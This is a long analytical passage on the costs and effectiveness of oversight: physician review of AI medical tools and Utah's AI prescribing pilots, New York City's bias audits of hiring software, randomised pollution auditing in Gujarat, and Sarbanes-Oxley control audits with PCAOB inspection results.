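If 5% of a tool's outputs were wrong and reviewers overcame wrong advice at these rates, a very experienced radiologist would review about 44 outputs for each error caught, and an inexperienced one about 101. If both worked at the same speed, the inexperienced reviewer would cost less per error caught only if paid less than 44% of what the very experienced one earns. The real rates could well be different, because the experimenters made up the suggestions, nobody's health was at stake, and the 30% error rate in the later set is very high.

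*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently, even though those outputs most need an expert's judgement. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

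Clinicians can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore help them reject bad advice but also lead them to ignore more good advice.

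Fear of a lawsuit may push doctors towards agreeing with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine, describes a randomised study published in 2025 by Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University. They asked 652 adults to judge a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56.3% of participants took the patient's side. This rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A hospital that has measured its own false alarm rate could therefore have useful evidence to show a jury.

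In a second study by the same group, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag. Reading every scan twice would protect the radiologist but use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary contracts that relax particular state rules. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced such a contract for an app that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults, choosing only from preapproved treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report for Becker's Hospital Review, writes that the app costs from $4.99 a month and that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they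 are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, according to the company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The company says the later sample covers 10% of prescriptions a month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The app can advance only if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, has no serious adverse events, and receives the state's written approval.

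Suppose a review takes five minutes and a physician's time costs $150 an hour, so that each review costs $12.50 (these figures are assumptions). On the company's description, with one prescription per patient, the routine checks would cost:

| Patients | Physician check | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription in advance | $25.00 |
| Up to the 500th | One physician reviews each case afterwards | $12.50 |
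| After the 500th | One physician reviews a 10% sample | $1.25 |

Two advance approvals would cost five months of a patient's fees, while the sample would cost a quarter of one month's fee. If only one physician approves the first prescriptions, as in Becker's account, the options in the first two rows cost the same. Reviewing after the decision instead of before it then saves no physician time. The patient gets a prescription within minutes, but loses the chance that somebody will stop a bad one.

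The large saving comes from sampling, which leaves 90% of routine prescriptions unread. If physicians would disagree with 5% of prescriptions, the most that the agreement target allows, 500 of every 10,000 patients in the sampling stage would receive a prescription that a physician would have changed. Physicians would review about 50 of those prescriptions, some weeks after the patients started treatment. Most of the other 450 patients would probably use a less suitable cream but not be seriously harmed. Acne is therefore a sensible place to start, but the results would not show how safe sampling is for riskier drugs.

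The safety targets are also weaker evidence than they sound. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The mammogram experiment suggests that agreement with physicians is a doubtful measure of accuracy if they see the AI's choice before making their own. The physicians may also have a stake in the result. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) identifies one member of the overseeing team as Nolla's chief medical adviser.

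Another company, Doctronic, has a Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions. Its own physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a third company, Legion, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly samples. Legion must have more requests checked and meet higher targets, which makes its early checking more expensive but considerably more informative.

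Legally, Nolla carries much of the remaining risk. Its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their remedies under every law the contract doesn't waive. In practice, few people would sue over a rash or three months of a useless cream, because the lawsuit would cost more than they could win. Patients therefore bear most of the small losses, so the company's share *s* in the decision rule is well below one for the errors that sampling is most likely to miss.

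Utah may soon make cheap checking harder to use outside such pilots. On 24 November the state published a draft law under which a clinician's review counts as "meaningful" only if it covers the specific output for the specific patient before that output takes effect. According to Nonalgorithmic, checking only a sample of outputs or reviewing them later would not count, and neither would review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary state contract, which could not waive malpractice liability. The draft rightly excludes rushed reviews, which do not protect patients, but it does not provide the extra clinicians needed to review every output properly.

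### Shared testing and developers' evidence

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, thinks the biggest obstacle for AI in health care is the lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). A shared testing service could provide some of that proof. It would spread the fixed cost over many hospitals and have enough patients. Twenty-one hospitals with 1,500 admissions each per year could reach 31,000 patients in one year, while one of them alone would need about two decades.

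KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations to test AI tools and report back. Publishing the results could help hospitals that can't run such tests, though findings from a large university hospital may not apply to a rural one.

The main objection to shared testing is that an average can hide a local failure. A model that catches 80% of cases across 21 hospitals of equal size might catch only 50% in one of them and 81.5% in the rest. Shared testing also requires hospitals to share or standardise sensitive records, and someone has to fund the service, though each hospital would prefer to use the results without contributing.

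Combining shared and local testing would avoid the worst of this. The shared service would measure accuracy precisely and by patient group, and each hospital would check only for gross failure on its own patients. About 30 local sepsis cases are usually enough to distinguish an AI that catches 50% of cases from one that catches 80%. The hospital with 1,500 admissions a year would see that many if 2% of its admissions had sepsis.

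Relying on the developer's evidence is cheaper still for the hospital. The developer knows the model best and can spread the cost of one large study over all its customers. But the study covers other hospitals' patients, and the developer has a commercial interest in good results. Some jurisdictions require an outside check before sale, as the EU does for many medical devices, but that doesn't show how a model will perform in a particular ward.

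American hospitals will soon lose their guaranteed access to this evidence. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software with predictive tools have had to give users 31 items of information, including the training data, how the developer validated the tool and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A federal rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes that duty from 28 December 2026. ONC justifies the rule's changes as a way to reduce burden and support innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected saving at $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which also drops many requirements unrelated to AI.

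Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, and Utah's draft law would require them to obtain it before using a tool. A large health system may well get it that way, but a small hospital that depends on one supplier for its entire record system has much less bargaining power and is also less likely to test the model itself.

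## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Employers in New York City that rely heavily on software to choose between applicants must have an outside auditor test it every year for differences in results between the sexes and between racial groups. American hospitals, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether to test a predictive model on their own patients. The city council passed the audit requirement in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law to create a system of third-party audits for AI.

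### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

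The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, software meets this definition if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision and the interview and references 30% each. It would not need one if it gave the score 33%, the interview 34% and the references 33%.

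The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the developer or have a financial interest in either. The rules require no professional qualification, and they let the company under audit pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep that company happy. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had asked another of their own departments to do an early audit, reasoning that it counted as independent.

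### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

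The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the fourteen combinations of these with sex, for a total of up to 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability.

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the software if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

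A ratio from a small sample can mislead. With 100 applicants of each sex, a gap as large as the one in the example would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the software treated men and women alike. An auditor would need roughly 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Small employers won't have that many, and few employers will have enough applicants from the smaller racial groups.

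Some software scores applicants without selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But an employer that interviews only the highest scorers may get a very different result, as in this invented example:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
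| Among the 20 highest scores | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The published ratio would be a perfect 1.00, although the employer interviews three men for every woman.

### Who buys the audits and what they cost

Employers must get the audit, even though another company usually built the software. The city has power over employers within its borders, but many developers are based elsewhere. Developers can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, as Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, several of whom had struggled to get data from developers. One said that getting the developer to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles for clients trying to comply.

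Some developers buy audits of their own products, partly to reassure customers. Pandologic, which makes recruitment software, said an audit by the firm it hired could cost from $20,000 to $75,000, depending on the complexity of the product and the analysis. The figure appears in *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*, an article from SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff. Because Pandologic was buying the audit, it had no obvious reason to advertise a price. But this is one company's estimate, and its audit covered more than the ratios the law requires. The auditors also examined, for example, whether advertising a job in additional postal areas made the pool of candidates more diverse.

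An audit is largely a fixed cost. If an audit cost $50,000, an employer with 1,000 applicants a year would pay $50 per applicant to buy its own. If a developer bought one audit for 100 such employers, it would cost $500 per employer, or 50 cents per applicant. The city allows employers to share an audit this way if each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told CFO, a business news site, that smaller companies don't have enough data for a real audit, so they should push the requirement onto the developer.

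Brown is right about the statistics, but a shared audit can hide an employer whose use of the software is discriminatory. Suppose 20 employers pool their data, each with the same number of male and female applicants. Nineteen select half of the men and half of the women, while the last selects half of the men and a quarter of the women. The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.975, and the last employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.5.

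Gerchick and colleagues found 44 published audit reports by 11 auditors from July 2023 to early November 2024. Three firms wrote more than half of them, with Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group at 20% each and BABL AI at 16%. At Pandologic's prices, the auditors would have earned between $0.9 million and $3.3 million in total for all 44 reports. Unpublished audits would add to this, but the market is still very small. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than audits, which a client might buy only once a year.

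Applicants pay nothing for the audit but bear much of the loss when it misses bias. They can't sue an employer for breaking the audit rules, though they can still sue for discrimination. In that case, an audit table that pools applicants to many companies would be weak evidence about the company that rejected them.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

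The 95% of employers without a visible audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses it. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but have chosen not to publish it, or have published it where nobody can find it. It may also have sent its notices by email or post. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Sharma and Molamohammadi later cited the 5% as the share of employers that posted "required reports", but nobody knows how many of the 391 had to post one.

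Only 26 employers answered emails from Wright and colleagues, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. Lawyers at Proskauer, a firm that advises employers, explain that a tool needs no audit if it gives a human decision-maker just one data point among several. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

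Employers with poor results have a good reason not to publish them, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The decision rule at the beginning assumed that checking reduces the decider's losses, but a public audit that finds bias can increase them. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in the companion study by Groves and colleagues had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

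The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, but the auditors, who gave no counts, may also be mistaken, or employers with better software may be more likely to comply. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, but it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

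### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit that employers, developers and auditors had made public. The city keeps no central list, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours locating the documents and extracting their contents. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are breaking it.

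In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex. The 53% counts audits, while the other study's figure of nine low ratios out of 386 counts individual ratios, so the two results differ much less than they appear to. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, and the ratios were independent, an audit with 23 of them would contain at least one low ratio about 42% of the time.

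Missing information about applicants is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several of them the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out, but not to work out how much the omission could matter. Gerchick and colleagues did this by asking what would happen if all *x* unknown applicants belonged to one group. If that group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *k*, its true selection rate must then lie between

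*k* / (*a* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.9 for women. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/140 to 85/140. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.21. The audit result is therefore consistent with either considerable bias against women or bias against men.

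In the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still too high for readers to treat a published ratio above 0.8 as proof that the software is fair.

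Courtney Stieber, a lawyer who represents employers, told CFO that some avoid asking about applicants' sex and race so as not to discriminate. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that people in the field sometimes guess race and sex from names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

If too little real data exists, an auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. At least one of these audits used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the software treats people. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the developer HireVue that had many identical figures and probably came from the same analysis. The city's rules on pooled data may allow this, but the reader can't tell how many of the applicants applied to the employer that posted the audit.

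### The Comptroller's audit of the regulator

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, one of the largest sellers of these audits,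 so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

Both offices examined the same companies, so the difference probably comes from how carefully each one looked. The department had a workbook for investigating violations and could ask the city's technology office for advice, but it used neither in these reviews. It took the 32 names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so students and non-profit staff had done the expensive part of the search at no cost to the city. The sample contained only employers that had published something, so neither office could learn from it how many others should have done so.

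The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, and it received only two in two years. The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they made test calls to 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. A better telephone service would only partly solve the problem, because an applicant who receives no notice has little chance of learning that software scored the application, let alone that the employer needed an audit.

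In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

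An employer that publishes nothing faces little risk of a large fine. The maximum fine for a full year of daily use is about $547,000, so an employer that cared only about fines would buy a $50,000 audit if the chance of the maximum fine were above 9%. The actual chance has been far lower. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions were rare and that the department had not checked whether employers fixed the problems.

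### Employers' objections

Employers' lawyers thought the law was unfair as well as unclear. Bloomberg Government's *New York City's AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023) quotes one who objected that employers would be liable for faulty audits of software that other companies had built. The complaint is reasonable for a small employer, which has little power to make a developer hand over data, but a large employer can insist on access before it signs the contract.

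Employers also had little time to prepare, since the city issued its final rules in April 2023, less than three months before the law took effect. Robert Szyba, a colleague of Stieber's, told CFO that the ten-day notice period could be a burden for hospitals and other large employers that must process many candidates quickly. That objection is less convincing, because the rules allow employers to post the notice on the employment section of their websites. An employer that keeps a suitable notice there shouldn't have to wait ten days for each new applicant.

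Some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This removes any bias the software added to their hiring, but applicants may not be better off. The city doesn't require audits of human recruiters, so nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software treat applicants more fairly.

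### A loose law or an under-equipped regulator?

Both Wright and colleagues and Groves and colleagues mainly blame the way the city wrote the law. More inspectors would not create a pass mark, put a duty on developers or replace the median with the cut-off that an employer actually uses. Groves and colleagues found that developers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools, and that civil society groups had warned that the words "substantially assist", which stayed in, would let employers declare themselves exempt. However, the narrow three-part test comes from the department's rules, not the council's law, so the department could presumably widen it without the council.

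The Comptroller's findings support the view that the department was under-equipped, or at least did not use the means it had. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department seldom attempts it. Both may be partly right if the department is free to look for breaches but can't easily force an employer to show how it makes decisions.

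A rough estimate suggests that lack of money is a poor excuse for missing faults in published audits. Assuming an expert spent ten hours on each of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, the work would take 440 hours, or about a fifth of one full-time job for a year. Thin staffing explains much better why the department fails to find employers that publish nothing. Whether the law covers an employer depends on how much weight its recruiters give to a score, and the department can learn that only by asking each employer. At ten hours each, 10,000 employers would occupy about 48 full-time investigators for a year. Many of the European authorities that will enforce the EU's AI rules are also thinly staffed.

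The wording of the law therefore largely determines what it costs to enforce. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that gives job seekers a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use the result. Sharma and Molamohammadi count more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. If the department spent ten hours on each of 250 products, it would need 2,500 hours, a little over a year's work for one person, to decide which ones the law covers. It would still have to find out which employers use those products, but no longer how each employer weighs a score against an interview.

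## Auditors paid by those they audit

The firms that audit hiring software in New York City take their fees from the employers and developers whose tools they examine. Most other audit markets work the same way, and in two of them researchers or regulators have checked the auditors' work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised trial of a different way to hire and pay pollution auditors. In the United States, a regulator has spent more than twenty years inspecting the firms that audit company accounts.

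### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, takes samples of waste water and boiler smoke, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, which means many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

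Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) changed this arrangement for 233 of 473 factories during 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Teams from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

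Near the end of the trial, the colleges measured pollution at a sample of factories in both groups, which showed how honest the ordinary audits were. For particles in smoke, auditors whom the factories had chosen put 93% of factories within the legal limit. The repeat measurements put only 41% within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the results were approximately:

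| Share of readings within the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment and central pay |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. In the terms of the decision rule, the share *d* of violations that an audit caught rose from roughly 35% to 86%. (These are net figures, because pollution varies from day to day and some honest readings will differ from the repeat.)

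The treated factories also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few untreated factories had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

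Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against factories only slightly above it. More accurate audits changed a factory's behavior mainly where a severe penalty was likely.

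Every treated factory got the whole package, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements. The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the treated factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. The trial rules out better auditors at the treated factories as the explanation, because some audit firms worked for both groups at once and reported more violations at the treated factories.

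Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who earned more but faced no monitoring could keep the extra money without doing better work. If the only change were that the regulator repeated some measurements, factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling. The bonus alone probably wasn't enough either, because by the paper's estimates proper work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, while the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. Auditors presumably also feared losing their certificates or their next assignments.

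Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call the calculation far from definitive. It relies on uncertain values for the harm from pollution and counts only part of what factories spent to reduce pollution.

Gujarat adopted random assignment for the whole state in 2015, with software choosing the auditor and factories paying a fixed price. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also call for random assignment. These rules leave the fees to later guidelines and don't specify how often measurements must be repeated, though an official's report overrides the auditor's if the two conflict. The auditor's listed tasks also include audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. A regulator that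 adopts only part of the trial's package can't count on the same results.

### Section 404 and the cost to small companies

Companies listed on American stock markets must have an outside firm audit their annual accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and Section 404 of the act requires checks on the system that produces those accounts. A company's managers must assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. Under Section 404(b), the outside auditor must test these controls and give its own opinion on them.

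Much of this work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, put the cost of Section 404(b) at $210,000 per company per year. That is 0.42% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million. A company with revenue of $5 billion could pay ten times as much and spend only 0.04%.

Iliev (2010) measured what Section 404 cost companies in its first year, when it applied to those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. The study compared companies just above and just below that threshold, which should be similar in other ways. Complying roughly doubled a small company's audit fees and reduced its market value. Some companies kept their float just under the threshold to avoid the rule, which would distort a simple comparison, so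 Iliev used each company's float from 2002, before anyone knew where the threshold would be.

Newer estimates are lower. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 98 companies that lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 in that year, and it attributed only part of the increase to Section 404(b). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) discusses both studies in support of its plan to exempt many more companies. The exemptions had already grown in stages:

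| Year | Who became exempt from the control audit |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Companies with a public float below $75 million, after years of postponements |
| 2012 | Most newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), for up to five years |
| 2020 | Companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million |
| 2026 (proposed) | All companies with a float below $2 billion, and larger ones in their first five years |

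The proposal would exempt 1,596 companies from the control audit, about 60% of those that still need one. If each saved $210,000 a year, the total would be about $335 million. The actual savings would probably be higher, because these companies are larger than the ones used to make the $210,000 estimate. The 1,146 companies that the SEC expects to stay in the top category account for 93.5% of the public float of all companies in its data.

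The law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make it the norm for about 81% of domestic companies. *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, from the accounting industry's Center for Audit Quality, also defends control audits, which the center's members sell. Evidence on whether exemptions do harm is more useful than knowing either side's interest. SEC staff found in 2011 that the auditor's involvement makes financial reports more reliable. In the SEC's own 2020 data, low-revenue companies with a control audit had to withdraw and correct their accounts less often than those without one.

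Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) compared the fees saved by companies exempt from control audits with the losses from weaknesses those companies left uncorrected. According to the SEC, they found that control audits added an average of $73,165 a year to a small company's audit fees. They estimated that exempt companies together saved about $390 million but earned about $720 million less because some did not fix weak controls. Share prices were also slow to reflect the hidden weaknesses, which delayed falls in value of about $935 million. That sum is largely a transfer between investors, since people who sold before the fall gained what the buyers lost.

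The lost earnings are almost twice the savings, but they are harder to estimate. Nobody had audited the exempt companies' controls, so Ge, Koester and McVay had to infer which companies had weaknesses they did not report. The savings, meanwhile, leave out the time of the companies' own staff. Iliev had concluded instead that the costs outweighed the benefits for small companies. The findings may differ partly because he studied a year in which companies paid start-up costs and auditors worked under a more demanding standard, which the regulator replaced in 2007.

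Companies exempt from the control audit can buy one voluntarily, but fewer than 6% did so in 2024. This could mean that the audit isn't worth its price to most of them. The decision rule also predicts low uptake if managers bear only a share *s* of the loss from bad accounts. The SEC cautions that companies may ignore benefits that go to others, such as investors' greater confidence in the market as a whole.

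### What inspectors find in American audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors. Each year it visits the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it visits other firms every three years. Its inspectors examine a selection of audits and record a serious deficiency when the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

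The PCAOB reports that inspectors found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined across all firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate was lower for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose audit clients make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives their combined rate as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024.

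In the 2025 inspections it dropped to 8%. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and its inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

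The Big Four's improvement in PCAOB inspections is too large to be chance. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and in 3 of 64 a year later, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) asks whether the audits improved or the regulator became more lenient. If earlier trends had continued, the four firms' combined deficiency rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Since 2025 the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB also finalised the four firms' reports on different dates over nine weeks, whereas it had dated the previous year's reports on the same day. The writer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but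 admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The same regulator still found a third of BDO's and Grant Thornton's audits deficient, which is evidence against a general loosening but doesn't rule out special treatment for the largest firms. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) warns that inspection results are not a full measure of a firm's quality. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate across all audits is probably lower than the published rates.

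### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

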